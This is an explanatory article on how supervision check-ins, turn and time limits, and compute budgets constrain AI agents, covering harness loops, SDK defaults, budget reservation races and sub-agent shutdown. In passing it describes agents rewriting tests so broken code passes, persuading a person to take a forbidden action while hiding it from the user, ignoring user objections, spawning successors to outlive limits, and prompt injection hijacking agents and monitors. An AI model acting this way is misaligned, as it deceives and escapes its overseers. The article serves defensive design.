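# Short supervision intervals and compute budgets as safety limits on AI agents

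## What the two limits are and what they are meant to prevent

An AI agent is an AI model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal and chooses its own next step. It can write and test software, search the web or run a small shop for hours with nobody watching. The people who deploy it can limit it in two fairly blunt ways. They can make it stop at set intervals until a human has looked at its work, and they can cap the computing power, money or number of copies it may use. Most of the appeal of these limits is that nobody has to predict what the agent will do wrong, but for the same reason they interrupt good work along with bad.

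### One coding task

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a website's login module. The agent's model only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, this includes running commands, collecting their output and managing permissions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a request. The harness combines the programmer's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. For the login bug, the next calls might read three files, run the tests, edit the faulty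 function and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message. A run is all the work from the instruction to that message, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions and results. One run can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Without outside intervention, the loop runs until the model ends it. Even the limit on how much text the model can take in does not end the loop, because Codex condenses the conversation when it grows too long and then continues. But every step passes through the harness, which can stop the loop by not running the next step.

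### How each limit would end the run

A supervision interval is the longest time an agent can act, or the most steps it can take, before a check-in, when a human reviews its work and can stop it. OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, says that deployers can make agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them.

If the interval for the login bug is 30 tool calls, the harness holds back the next query to the model after the thirtieth call and shows the programmer the changed files. If she finds that the agent has spent its last twenty calls rewriting the tests so that the broken function passes, she can end the run. If she is away, the agent waits. A log she never opens does not count as a check-in, and neither does a review by someone who cannot halt the run.

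Developers also have a more everyday reason for interim checks. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study of 35 developers of agent products, one developer said that these checks meant users didn't have to wait an hour for any feedback and could steer the agent while it was still working.

A compute budget is a ceiling on the tokens, money, chip-hours or tool calls that a run, a user or an organisation may use. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and model use is usually priced by the token.) A concurrency cap similarly limits how many agents may run at the same time. In its experiments, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) limits each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds. Under those settings, work on the login bug would end at the hundredth model call at the latest, with no human present, whether or not the bug was fixed, and possibly with the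 function half rewritten. OpenAI's white paper gives the example of an agent that somebody shuts down after it has sent two of the invitations to a five-person meeting, and recommends that agents prepare a fallback for such interruptions in advance.

A deadline that automatically ends the run is a time budget. It becomes a check-in only if a human then decides what happens next. Designers often combine budgets with check-ins. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage networks and IT systems, recommends budgets for tool calls, tokens and time, partly because reaching a limit automatically requires the agent to stop, escalate or undo its changes.

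### Time and scale

The damage from a fault in an AI agent depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed and how many resources the agent can use. A short supervision interval is meant to reduce the time, and a compute budget is meant to limit the resources. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating coding agents, reports that a single runaway agent used about $15 in tokens before anyone detected it, and estimates that ten or more agents failing in parallel could spend over $100 an hour. These sums are small, but the loss grows with both the number of agents and the time, so a fault shared by ten agents for one hour costs about as much as the same fault in one agent for ten hours.

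Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, adapt a formula from credit risk to express the expected harm from an AI agent in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", or how far the damage can reach. The probability is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at any one step and T is the number of steps before review. As an illustration, if h is one in a thousand, the probability is about 10% over 100 steps, 18% over 200 and 63% over 1,000. The formula holds h constant, which is doubtful for an agent that builds on its own earlier mistakes.

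Check-ins do not make the first fault less likely unless the reviewer steers the agent away from it beforehand, because ten intervals of 100 steps contain as many opportunities for a harmful action as one interval of 1,000. Shorter intervals do reduce the number of steps that follow a fault, provided the reviewer notices it at the next check-in. If a fault falls at a random point, half an interval passes on average before that check-in, which is 50 steps for the shorter intervals and 500 for the longer one. A budget lowers the probability of a fault over the whole run by shortening the run, which leaves some tasks unfinished.

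*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and agents. In 152 of its 695 cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 38 of those, the agent kept acting on a false picture of the situation and carried the error into its next steps. The collection also includes cases where no realistic check-in interval would have helped, because the agent completed a consequential action faster than anyone could react. In others, the user objected and the agent continued anyway. The harness therefore has to stop the agent itself, because a check-in that only sends the model a message is a weak one.

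Irreversible harm is the harder problem. Nobody can call back a leaked dataset, however quickly they discover the leak. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention, not detection after the fact, can bring such harm within an acceptable limit. Their proof assumes that review never intercepts the irreversible action. That will sometimes be false when there is a check-in every few steps, but for fast agents it is close enough to true that their conclusion still holds.

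These arguments all rest on a model and collected cases. No experiment found so far has randomly assigned agents to different intervals or budgets and measured the harm.

### Which failures the limits could affect

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions, and divides malfunctions into unreliability and loss of control. The failures that the two limits are meant to prevent include all three kinds.

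An agent's unintentional mistakes are a form of unreliability. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Mistakes like these build up over many steps and leave a clear record, so a person who checked the accounts every evening would probably have noticed the below-cost sales within a day or two. A spending cap would have limited the loss even if nobody had checked.

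In a runaway loop, an agent retries a failed step over and over. The harm is the wasted compute, so a compute budget is the natural remedy. A check-in would also end the loop, but it would happen later and require someone's attention.

The limits are less likely to work when an agent pursues its goal by forbidden means. OpenAI's white paper describes an agent that is allowed to send email but barred from some other action, so it emails a person and persuades them to take that action, while hiding the consequences from its user. A compute budget gives the agent fewer attempts to find such a workaround, but once it has found one, sending the email uses almost none of the budget. A check-in helps if the workaround is visible in the trajectory and the reviewer has time to find it among hundreds of routine calls.

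An outsider can also hijack an agent, typically by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Some attackers only want to exhaust the victim's resources, and *Bounded Autonomy* uses caps as a direct defence against them. But an attacker who wants to steal a customer database needs perhaps five tool calls, and neither limit is likely to stop the agent that soon unless it is so tight that the agent is of little use for ordinary work.

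### What the limits are not

An approval gate stops an agent before a particular kind of action, however much time has passed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers. It lets an agent read data from live systems freely, holds each change to those systems until a human has seen the exact command and a preview of its effect, and refuses deletions outright. The design treats budgets separately. For the login bug, the obvious place for a gate is just before the new code joins the live website. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains that the review has to come before the merge because a misbehaving agent's code can merge and reach a product after the agent is detected but before it is taken down.

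Gates are better suited than check-ins to irreversible actions. However, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that gates can miss a series of actions that are harmless individually but dangerous together. A reviewer who approves each action separately may never see their combined effect. A check-in shows the reviewer the accumulated work, and a budget limits how long the series can get.

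A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts what an agent can access, however long the agent runs. It may be designed to cover only some of the agent's tools. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers the built-in tool for running commands, but tools supplied by outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

An automated monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reviews an agent's activity and can alert a human or pause the run. The non-profit Partnership on AI recommends monitoring in real time because incidents arise from the agent's actions as they happen. A monitor can cut the detection delay (the time until someone able to stop the agent learns of a harmful action) far below what any schedule of human checks allows. But a monitor steps in only when it flags a problem, whereas a scheduled check-in happens regardless. OpenAI also warns that planted text that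 hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor reading it.

Legal thresholds on training compute apply to the computing power a developer uses to make a model, whereas a compute budget limits what the finished model uses when it runs. The thresholds help determine which duties the developer has, but the same model can run for a minute or a week, and the law does not automatically limit that use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most agents count as AI systems under the European Union's AI Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems.

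### Why a 16-hour time horizon is not a 16-hour run

Discussions of long-running agents often cite the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* answers the question whether this is how long agents can act autonomously with a flat no. The hours measure how difficult the task is, by the time that human experts needed for it. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer actions and write code more quickly. At four times human speed, a 16-hour task takes an agent four hours. (Sixteen hours is also where METR's present set of tasks stops giving reliable readings.)

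An agent can also run for longer than its horizon. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon can work through a thousand one-hour problems in a row or repeat the same failed command all night.

An agent's speed matters more than its horizon when choosing a supervision interval. Between hourly check-ins, an agent working at four times human speed can do what would take a skilled person half a day. The horizon also does not show which tasks are safe to delegate. The headline figure is based on a 50% success rate, but METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

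### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, so a more capable agent need not run with less supervision. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

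The essay describes one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, doing the same research assignment at every level. An operator does the planning, while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and progress. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something like a password or consent to a consequential step. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. At this last level, according to the essay, simple errors can compound over many steps while the agent consumes significant resources.

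The programmer could give the login bug to the same agent at any of these levels. Regular check-ins keep her in something like the consultant's role, and removing them moves her towards the observer's. A compute budget doesn't change the level of autonomy. An agent that runs unsupervised on a $20 budget is still fully autonomous, but it can't run for very long. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) concludes that companies should treat autonomy as a privilege that has to be justified for each task, given the money, risk and human attention involved. Frequent check-ins mainly increase the human attention a task needs.

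People disagree about whether developers will remain free to choose. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* proposes that people keep the strategic decisions and give agents routine tasks under supervision. It also quotes a 2024 reply from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton that companies, governments and militaries might be forced to deploy autonomous systems widely once those systems are faster and cheaper than human workers. This would put particular pressure on the supervision interval, because a faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting for a human to check its work.

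## How a run is stopped for a human check

To stop a run for a human check, the harness must hold back the agent's next step, save the work, show a person what the agent has done and wait for a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both supply toolkits that stop an agent at a set limit and let a developer resume the run later. The developer decides whether anyone reviews the work in between.

### From the trigger to the decision

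Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how runs are stopped in the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit that lets developers build the loop behind Claude Code, its coding agent, into their own software. The SDK counts turns, or passes through the loop, and stops a run at a set limit. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixing failing tests runs them in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth. With a limit of two turns, the run stops before the agent has changed anything. With a limit of three, the agent fixes the code, but the run ends in an error without a report, because the report also counts as a turn.

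The limit takes effect between turns, so the agent first finishes its current turn. A manual pause works the same way. In Codex's goal mode, the agent keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or has used up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). According to a developer's post on DEV Community, the pause command for this mode takes effect only after the current turn ends. The wait is usually short, but a turn can include a command that runs for half an hour.

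When a run reaches its limit, Anthropic's SDK returns the reason for the stop, the number of turns, the cost and a session ID. The developer's program can later use the ID to restore the whole conversation, including the files the agent read and the actions it took, or to branch off a copy and try a different approach. OpenAI's Agents SDK works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes an error that ends the run at the turn limit and a saved state from which developers can resume an interrupted run. OpenAI also offers a managed service that stores the history for developers, but those who use the SDK have to arrange most of the storage themselves.

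A saved conversation does not record changes made outside it while the run is stopped. If the programmer with the login bug undoes one of the agent's edits during a check-in, the resumed agent still has its edited version in context until it reads the file again, so she has to tell it what she changed.

When a run hits the limit, the result that the SDK returns gives a reviewer very little information. It lacks the closing text that a successful run includes, so the developer has to gather the changed files, the test results or the transcript. One user of OpenAI's SDK complained on the company's forum, in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, about being unable to retrieve the final output or the last tool result after the error, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work.

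Even a full transcript of the main conversation can omit much of the work done in a run. In Anthropic's SDK, a sub-agent (a second agent that the main one starts for part of the task) returns only its final response, so the main conversation doesn't include its steps. Like Codex, the SDK also condenses long conversations, so a summary may have replaced the older messages. Developers can save the original for a reviewer by attaching a hook, which is their own code that runs at a fixed point in the loop, to archive the full transcript before the SDK condenses it.

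The reviewer then ends the run or lets it continue, perhaps with new instructions. Those instructions can disappear the next time the SDK condenses the conversation, so Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the SDK adds to every request. For example, if the programmer decides at a check-in that the agent must leave the tests alone, that rule belongs in the file.

### What each trigger catches

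A clock limit catches an agent that is stuck. AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how an agent can sit idle for a long time after calling an external system that starts a slow task the agent has no information about. No turns pass while it waits, so a turn limit would never end the run.

But elapsed time is a poor measure of how much an agent has done. In 20 minutes, an agent that needs two minutes per turn takes ten turns, and one that needs ten seconds takes 120. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes software that calculates the turn limit from the task's complexity, the timeout and the model's speed, so that a fast model gets more turns than a slow one in the same time. That makes sense for finishing tasks, but it gives the reviewer of a fast model more to read.

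A turn limit catches quick retry loops and keeps the amount of work between check-ins roughly constant. The amount still varies because one turn can contain several tool calls, and one tool call can start a script that deletes a thousand files. A turn also has no natural maximum length. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, gives one type of command 1,800 seconds by default, and users can turn off the timer by setting it to zero.

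An approval gate can catch a harmful action before it happens, but only if that action is behind the gate. According to OpenAI, the approval policy in Codex determines when the agent must ask first, for example before it leaves its sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. An agent that rewrites the login tests to make a broken function pass doesn't have to ask, because it is only editing files in a folder where it has permission to do so. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, a project can also require a person's approval before a run by one of GitHub's automated agents starts. This prevents unwanted runs, but the reviewer has no work to review yet.

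Some agents can also stop to ask their user a question, and Anthropic's SDK includes a tool for this. This works well when a request is ambiguous, for example when "fix the login" might include the password-reset page, and it takes little of the user's time because the agent asks only when something is unclear. But the agent won't ask about a problem the model doesn't recognise, such as rewriting the tests to fix a bug if the model treats that as normal. An agent that is working against its user's wishes is even less likely to ask. A developer who relies on the agent's questions therefore lets the agent set its own supervision interval.

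The last trigger is a periodic confirmation. The run ends unless a user confirms that it should continue, much like the "time out" in OpenAI's white paper. All the triggers above can fail if the notification goes to someone who has left the company or muted the channel. With this one, the run ends if nobody responds, so it is especially useful for stopping abandoned agents. It doesn't catch harm between two confirmations, and a user can easily confirm without looking at the work.

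### Time and turn limits in current products

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside a code repository, on a schedule or in response to events such as a new bug report. The agents can be GitHub's Copilot or models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its limits appear below with those of the two toolkits and Codex. The values come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, and GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* and *Ephemerals*, except for the turn limit for OpenAI's SDK. That limit comes from Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of the reference for version 0.6.0, so the current default may differ.

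| Setting | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK: turns | No limit | Run ends with an error; a developer can resume the session |
| OpenAI Agents SDK: turns | 10 (version 0.6.0) | Run ends with an error |
| Codex: each worker agent in a batch job | 30 minutes | Worker times out |
| Codex: each call to a tool on an outside server | 60 seconds | Call times out |
| GitHub: the step in which the agent works | 20 minutes | Step times out |
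| GitHub: other jobs in the workflow | 6 hours | Job times out |
| GitHub: "stop-after" | Deadline chosen by the developer | No new runs start; current runs finish |

The defaults differ a lot. An agent built with Anthropic's SDK runs by default until the model determines that it has finished. Anthropic considers this fine for narrow tasks but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. Its sample code for a one-off job in a container sets a limit of 20 turns.

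GitHub's "stop-after" field prevents new runs after a deadline but, despite its name, doesn't stop an agent that is already working. GitHub counts the deadline from when the developer compiles the workflow (converts it into the form that GitHub executes), and the shortest setting is an hour. A runaway agent would hit the 20-minute timeout long before that.

Even so, "stop-after" is the closest of these settings to a periodic confirmation. A weekly workflow with a 30-day deadline lapses unless somebody renews it. *Ephemerals* requires a special option for the renewal. Under the older rule in *Triggers*, compiling the workflow again for any reason resets the deadline. The older rule is much weaker, because a developer who recompiles to correct an unrelated setting would give the agent another 30 days without deciding to. Neither rule requires anyone to read what the agent did in the previous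 month.

The makers mostly justify these limits by cost and reliability. GitHub says "stop-after" is meant to control costs and prevent "indefinite execution". AWS rates the risk of having no timeouts as high, but the benefit it describes is that timeouts free up resources and prevent one stalled agent from blocking others. When GitHub added a turn limit for agents that use Claude Code, *Add max-turns feature* (dsyme, 2025) called it a "crucial safety mechanism", but the dangers it named were runaway loops and the bill for model use.

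The purpose of a limit affects how people set it. AWS suggests rounding timeouts up to avoid ending work unnecessarily. This is sensible for clearing stalled processes, but anyone who wants a person to see the work early would round down. These documents describe only how the software should behave and contain no measurements of whether the limits prevent harm.

### When nobody answers

If the programmer is away when the agent reaches a check-in, the harness can wait, refuse the pending action, end the run or carry on. Carrying on means that no check-in took place, and developers sometimes choose this in advance. Codex's approval policy can be set to "never", which OpenAI recommends for runs without a user present. Codex then doesn't pause for approval, so the sandbox has to keep the agent in bounds. Another Codex setting sends approval requests to a reviewer sub-agent. This replaces the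 human with an automated monitor, which may be a reasonable choice, but it does not shorten the supervision interval.

Anthropic's SDK denies a tool call by default if the developer's rules don't cover the tool and the developer has supplied no code for asking a person. This is the safer default for that one action, but the run continues. Anthropic notes that after receiving the rejection message, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. The different approach may well be harmless, but it may also reach the same result through a tool that needs no approval. A harness meant to hold the agent for a check-in therefore has to pause the whole loop.

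AWS recommends ending sessions that are waiting for user input. This is safe for a check-in if the harness has saved the work, because the user can resume the session later. OpenClaw has a ten-minute window for certain approvals, and the model cannot change it through the arguments it writes. That protection is worth copying, since a time limit does little to restrict an agent that can extend it.

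### Work that outlives the run

Stopping the loop prevents the model from choosing another step, but it doesn't stop what earlier steps started. If the agent started a web server or a script that copies a database, the operating system keeps that process running after the agent stops. If it started sub-agents in the background, each has its own loop, so they may still be editing files while the reviewer looks at the stopped agent.

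Recursive shutdown is the obvious remedy. When the harness stops an agent, it also stops every agent and process which that agent started, directly or indirectly. To do this, the harness needs a record of which agent started which. It also has to block new sub-agents before it begins, because otherwise an agent that is still running could start another after the harness has listed what to stop. When a run reaches its spending cap, Anthropic's SDK blocks new sub-agents and stops background sub-agents that are still running, provided the Claude Code version is 2.1.217 or later. Anthropic describes this behaviour for the spending cap but not for the turn limit, so developers who rely on a turn limit should test what happens to their sub-agents.

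Recursive shutdown works only on agents the harness controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations' agents meet in a shared environment. In a shared environment, no single organisation controls the whole system. If the programmer's agent has asked another company's agent to do something, her harness can send a request to stop, but the work stops only if the other company's harness acts on it.

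The record can also get lost. If the main agent's process crashes, its sub-agents may keep running as orphans that are on nobody's list. Giving each sub-agent an expiry time when it starts deals with this, because software outside the sub-agent ends it at that time even if no one is tracking it. The 30-minute timeout for workers in Codex batch jobs has this effect.

A sub-agent's expiry time should come from its parent, the agent that started it. If every agent instead gets 30 minutes from its own start, an agent can start a successor in its 29th minute, the successor can do the same, and the chain can continue indefinitely. If no sub-agent can outlive its parent, the whole tree stops after 30 minutes. Some legitimate work will then run out of time, particularly work that starts late. A person can solve this by renewing the lifespan. If the harness renews it automatically for as long as the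 parent is running, the limit still clears up sub-agents orphaned by a crash but no longer gives anyone a reason to check the run.

### Restarts without review

A timeout is a check-in only if a human looks at the work before it resumes, but software usually responds to a timeout by trying again. AWS's guidance recommends automated retries "where appropriate". A retry is appropriate for an agent that stalled because a server was slow, but it gives an agent that ran out of time trying to get around a restriction another 20 minutes of attempts. The software can't easily distinguish the two because both runs end with the same error. AWS also recommends an alert after repeated timeouts, which at least brings in a person eventually.

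Schedules have a similar effect. A GitHub workflow that runs daily and times out after 20 minutes will start again the next day, even if nobody has opened yesterday's log. Each run is short, but the supervision interval is the time since a person last looked, which could be weeks. Messages can also restart an agent. In Anthropic's SDK, if another message is waiting in the queue when a run hits its turn limit, the SDK begins a new turn for that message and the count starts again from zero. When a person writes the messages, this is probably what he or she wants. When another program writes them, the agent can work through limit after limit without a pause. (The spending total, by contrast, keeps adding up across messages.)

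Willison explains that Codex's goal mode adds an instruction to continue at the end of a turn, so the agent doesn't wait for its user. But the post on DEV Community says that once a goal has used up its token budget, the user receives a notification and the goal stays paused until the user resumes it. This stop can serve as a check-in because the user can review the work before resuming, although nothing forces them to.

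To make the review hard to skip, the harness has to record that a run is on hold somewhere that survives a restart, and accept the release only from a reviewer, not from the agent or a retry script. GitHub already provides most of this. A project can require approval from named reviewers, whose accounts are separate from the agent's, before one workflow can start another.

### Runs that stop halfway

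Stopping an agent between turns is simple for the harness but can leave the task half done. An agent that is renaming a function in three files may have changed only the first when its turns run out, and the program won't start until someone finishes or reverses the change. This is a nuisance in a test copy, but on a live system it can cause the outage that the limit was supposed to prevent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out that in network operations the hard part is often putting a correct new configuration into effect without disruption. If an agent has to redirect traffic before it switches off a server, both the order of the steps and the point where a timeout interrupts them matter.

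A soft stop lets the agent finish what it is doing before the run ends. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex in goal mode receives a message as it nears its token budget and then wraps up its work instead of aborting mid-edit. This leaves fewer broken files, but it relies on the model to follow the message and gives extra time to an agent that a reviewer may want to stop immediately. A harness can combine soft and hard stops by asking the agent to finish, then ending the run after a short, fixed period whatever the agent is doing.

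Cleanup is more dependable when ordinary software does it. AWS recommends cleanup routines for sessions that time out. In GitHub's example, a workflow can lock a bug report while an agent works on it so that nobody else changes it, and the step that removes the lock runs even if the workflow fails. Otherwise, an agent that timed out would leave the report locked.

GitHub also avoids much of the problem by giving its agents read-only access. An agent can request a change, such as a new comment or issue, but a separate part of the workflow validates the request and carries it out. If the agent runs out of time partway through, it hasn't written anything to the repository directly, and a reviewer can discard the unfinished requests. This works when an agent can prepare all its changes before any are made, but not when it has to change a live system one step at a time and observe each result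 before choosing the next step. In that case, the harness needs a way to reverse each step before it allows the agent to take it.

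## How compute budgets and caps on the number of agents are enforced

Every model query and tool call passes through the harness, so the harness can count them and refuse more once the budget is used up. That is almost all a budget for a single agent needs. Enforcement is harder when a hundred agents draw on one budget at the same time, when agents start other agents, or when someone has to show afterwards that all the work was counted.

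### Units and levels

Developers can cap anything the harness can count. The figures below are only examples.

| Unit | Example of a cap | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 million per run | Work done by tools, such as a long script |
| Money | $1,000 per run | Harmful actions that cost almost nothing |
| Chip-hours | 500 per experiment | What the chips are working on |
| Tool calls | 400 per run | One call that starts a huge job |
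| Changes to live systems | 20 per hour | One change that does great damage |
| Agents at once | 10 per user | How many agents run one after another |

A budget measured in a single unit is rarely enough. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes budgets with limits in several units, which agents can't exchange for one another without separate permission. For example, an agent that repairs outages might be allowed to spend $500 and make 20 changes to live systems. Having $400 left wouldn't entitle it to a 21st change.

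A cap can apply to a single request, a run, a user or a whole organisation. Model providers let developers limit the length of each response. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a spending cap for one session of an agent that the company hosts. At the user level, *datasette-llm-limits 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) announces a plugin for a database tool. The plugin's sample settings allow each user $1 of model use in any 24 hours. An organisation can also set a monthly limit that covers all of these. It needs caps above the level of a run because a cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. If a developer sets a $20 budget on a scheduled agent, Anthropic's platform gives each scheduled session its own $20 budget, so an agent that starts hourly can spend $480 a day without exceeding its cap.

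The $20 budget is a total cap, which limits the eventual loss because it does not renew once spent. Willison's $1 is a rate cap, which renews over time and limits how much can be lost before anyone can react. If an agent may make 20 changes an hour and its operators take three hours to notice a fault, they have at most about 60 changes to undo. But a rate cap never ends the run, so a dollar a day can add up to $365 a year. A rate cap also gives less protection when its window is long, because an agent can use up a monthly allowance in one night.

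### Checking after a call or reserving before it

Suppose 100 agents share a cap of $1,000 and each model call costs up to $2. The simplest harness checks what the agents have already spent:

1. Before a call, compare recorded spending with the cap, and allow the call if spending is below it.
2. When the call returns, add its actual cost to the record.

If recorded spending is $999 and all 100 agents start a call at once, the harness allows every call. Together, the calls can cost another $200, which brings the total to $1,199. The possible overshoot is always close to the number of agents times the maximum cost of a call.

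A stricter harness reserves the maximum cost in advance:

1. Before a call, add together the money spent, the money reserved for calls in progress and the maximum cost of the new call. Refuse the call if the sum is above the cap.
2. Otherwise, reserve the maximum cost.
3. When the call returns, record its actual cost and release the rest of the reservation.

At $999, any new call would bring the sum to $1,001, so the harness doesn't admit it. Spending can't pass $1,000 as long as no call costs more than its reservation.

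The harness has to check the remaining budget and reserve the cost of a call in one step that no other agent can interrupt. If 100 agents share a $1,000 cap and the total is at $998, there is room for only one $2 call. But if all 100 check before any reserves, they all find room and the total can reach $1,198. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this error with three agents that shared a cap of $0.0006 and made calls costing $0.00023 each. Without a lock on the shared count, they exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. With a lock and reservations, they never did, although only one of the three agents got to make its call. The trials were nearly identical, so they show that the error can happen but not how often it would happen in practice.

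Existing tools commonly check spending afterwards. Khan also ran an agent stuck in a retry loop under a two-cent cap. Five existing mechanisms, which either limited the number of steps or checked the cost after each call, each let it overspend in all 30 runs. Khan's own software, which reserves the money first, never did. Anthropic's platform checks between requests, and the company warns that a session with a 50-cent budget may stop at 53 cents. In *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for that platform, a session with a ten-cent cap stopped at 12 cents. The overshoot can be much larger when the cap is small compared with the cost of one step. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports that a one-cent ceiling at the software firm Orbyt Labs stopped two runs only after their estimated costs had reached 48 and 40 cents. The firm's protocol had wrongly described this ceiling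 as a reservation.

For a single agent with a $1,000 budget, going over by $2 hardly matters. For groups, a cap on how many agents can run at once keeps the overrun small. In the example, reducing the number of agents from 100 to ten lowers the worst-case spending from $1,199 to $1,019.

Reserving money before each call leaves part of the budget unused, because the harness has to set aside enough for an expensive call every time. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what calls cost. If 100 agents each reserve $2 for a call that costs 40 cents, they tie up $200 for $40 of work. Under a $1,000 cap, the harness can no longer admit all 100 at once after spending passes $800, and at $900 it can admit only 50. In a small live test with a five-cent cap, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, with almost a cent unspent. More precise estimates are possible,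 but they added about one to two seconds to each call.

The guarantee also fails when the maximum is unknown. Some providers charge for hidden reasoning, which the model produces before its visible answer, and Khan points out that the usual limit on response length may not cover it. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit and reservations as a backup.

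### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

A parent agent with $100 might keep $10 for its own calls and give three sub-agents $30 each. The parent's own spending plus its sub-agents' budgets cannot exceed the parent's budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) builds this rule into a formal contract for each agent. If every agent follows the rule, the parent and all the agents below it can spend no more than $100 in total, because a sub-agent that starts others has to fund them from its own $30. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this limit, which still holds when agents retry failed work because retries draw on the same budget. Its method checks how the budget is divided before the first model call, so mistakes can be caught before any money is spent.

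Giving each agent its own $100 cap doesn't limit total spending. If the parent starts ten sub-agents and each of those starts ten more, the 111 agents can spend $11,100 without any of them exceeding its cap, and another level brings the total to $111,100. AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* warns against this mistake and tells developers to pass the parent's remaining budget and time to its sub-agents. For one AWS toolkit, it suggests putting the remaining budget in the sub-agent's instructions or in the data that accompanies the request. An instruction doesn't stop the model from overspending, so the harness still has to track spending.

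Giving each sub-agent a fixed share of the budget can leave money with one that barely needs it. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness for self-modifying agents in which a parent lends each sub-agent its share. The harness refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan to the parent when the sub-agent retires. Its guarantee covers one batch of loans at a time, so a developer who also wants to limit successive batches needs to keep a running total. In Anthropic's sessions, all the agents draw on one budget, so no money is tied up in separate shares, but one runaway sub-agent can use up the budget before the others have finished. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges each expense to the agent that incurs it and to every agent above it, so a sub-agent can have its own limit without raising its parent's limit.

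Agents can also overspend if unused budget is returned too early. Zhu and Wang describe a parent agent that may make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the parent assumes that A failed and reclaims A's allowance. B uses it for a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents made three payments with permission for two, although each step looked correct. Under Zhu and Wang's remedy, A's payment counts against the budget until the payment system confirms that it didn't happen. If nobody can find out, that part of the budget is never returned. Their proof assumes that every protected action passes through one gateway, and they tested the method with simulated crashes, not in a working business.

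### Limiting the number of agents

A harness can cap the number of agents running at once by issuing a fixed number of passes. Each agent needs a pass to start and returns it when it ends. If ten parent agents hold all ten passes and each waits for a sub-agent to start, none of them can continue. The harness should therefore refuse a request for a sub-agent when no pass is free, so that the parent can do the work itself instead of waiting indefinitely.

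A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't limit how many run over a whole day. If each agent works for five minutes, a cap of ten allows up to 2,880 agents a day. To limit the daily total, a developer needs a second count that doesn't go down when an agent ends.

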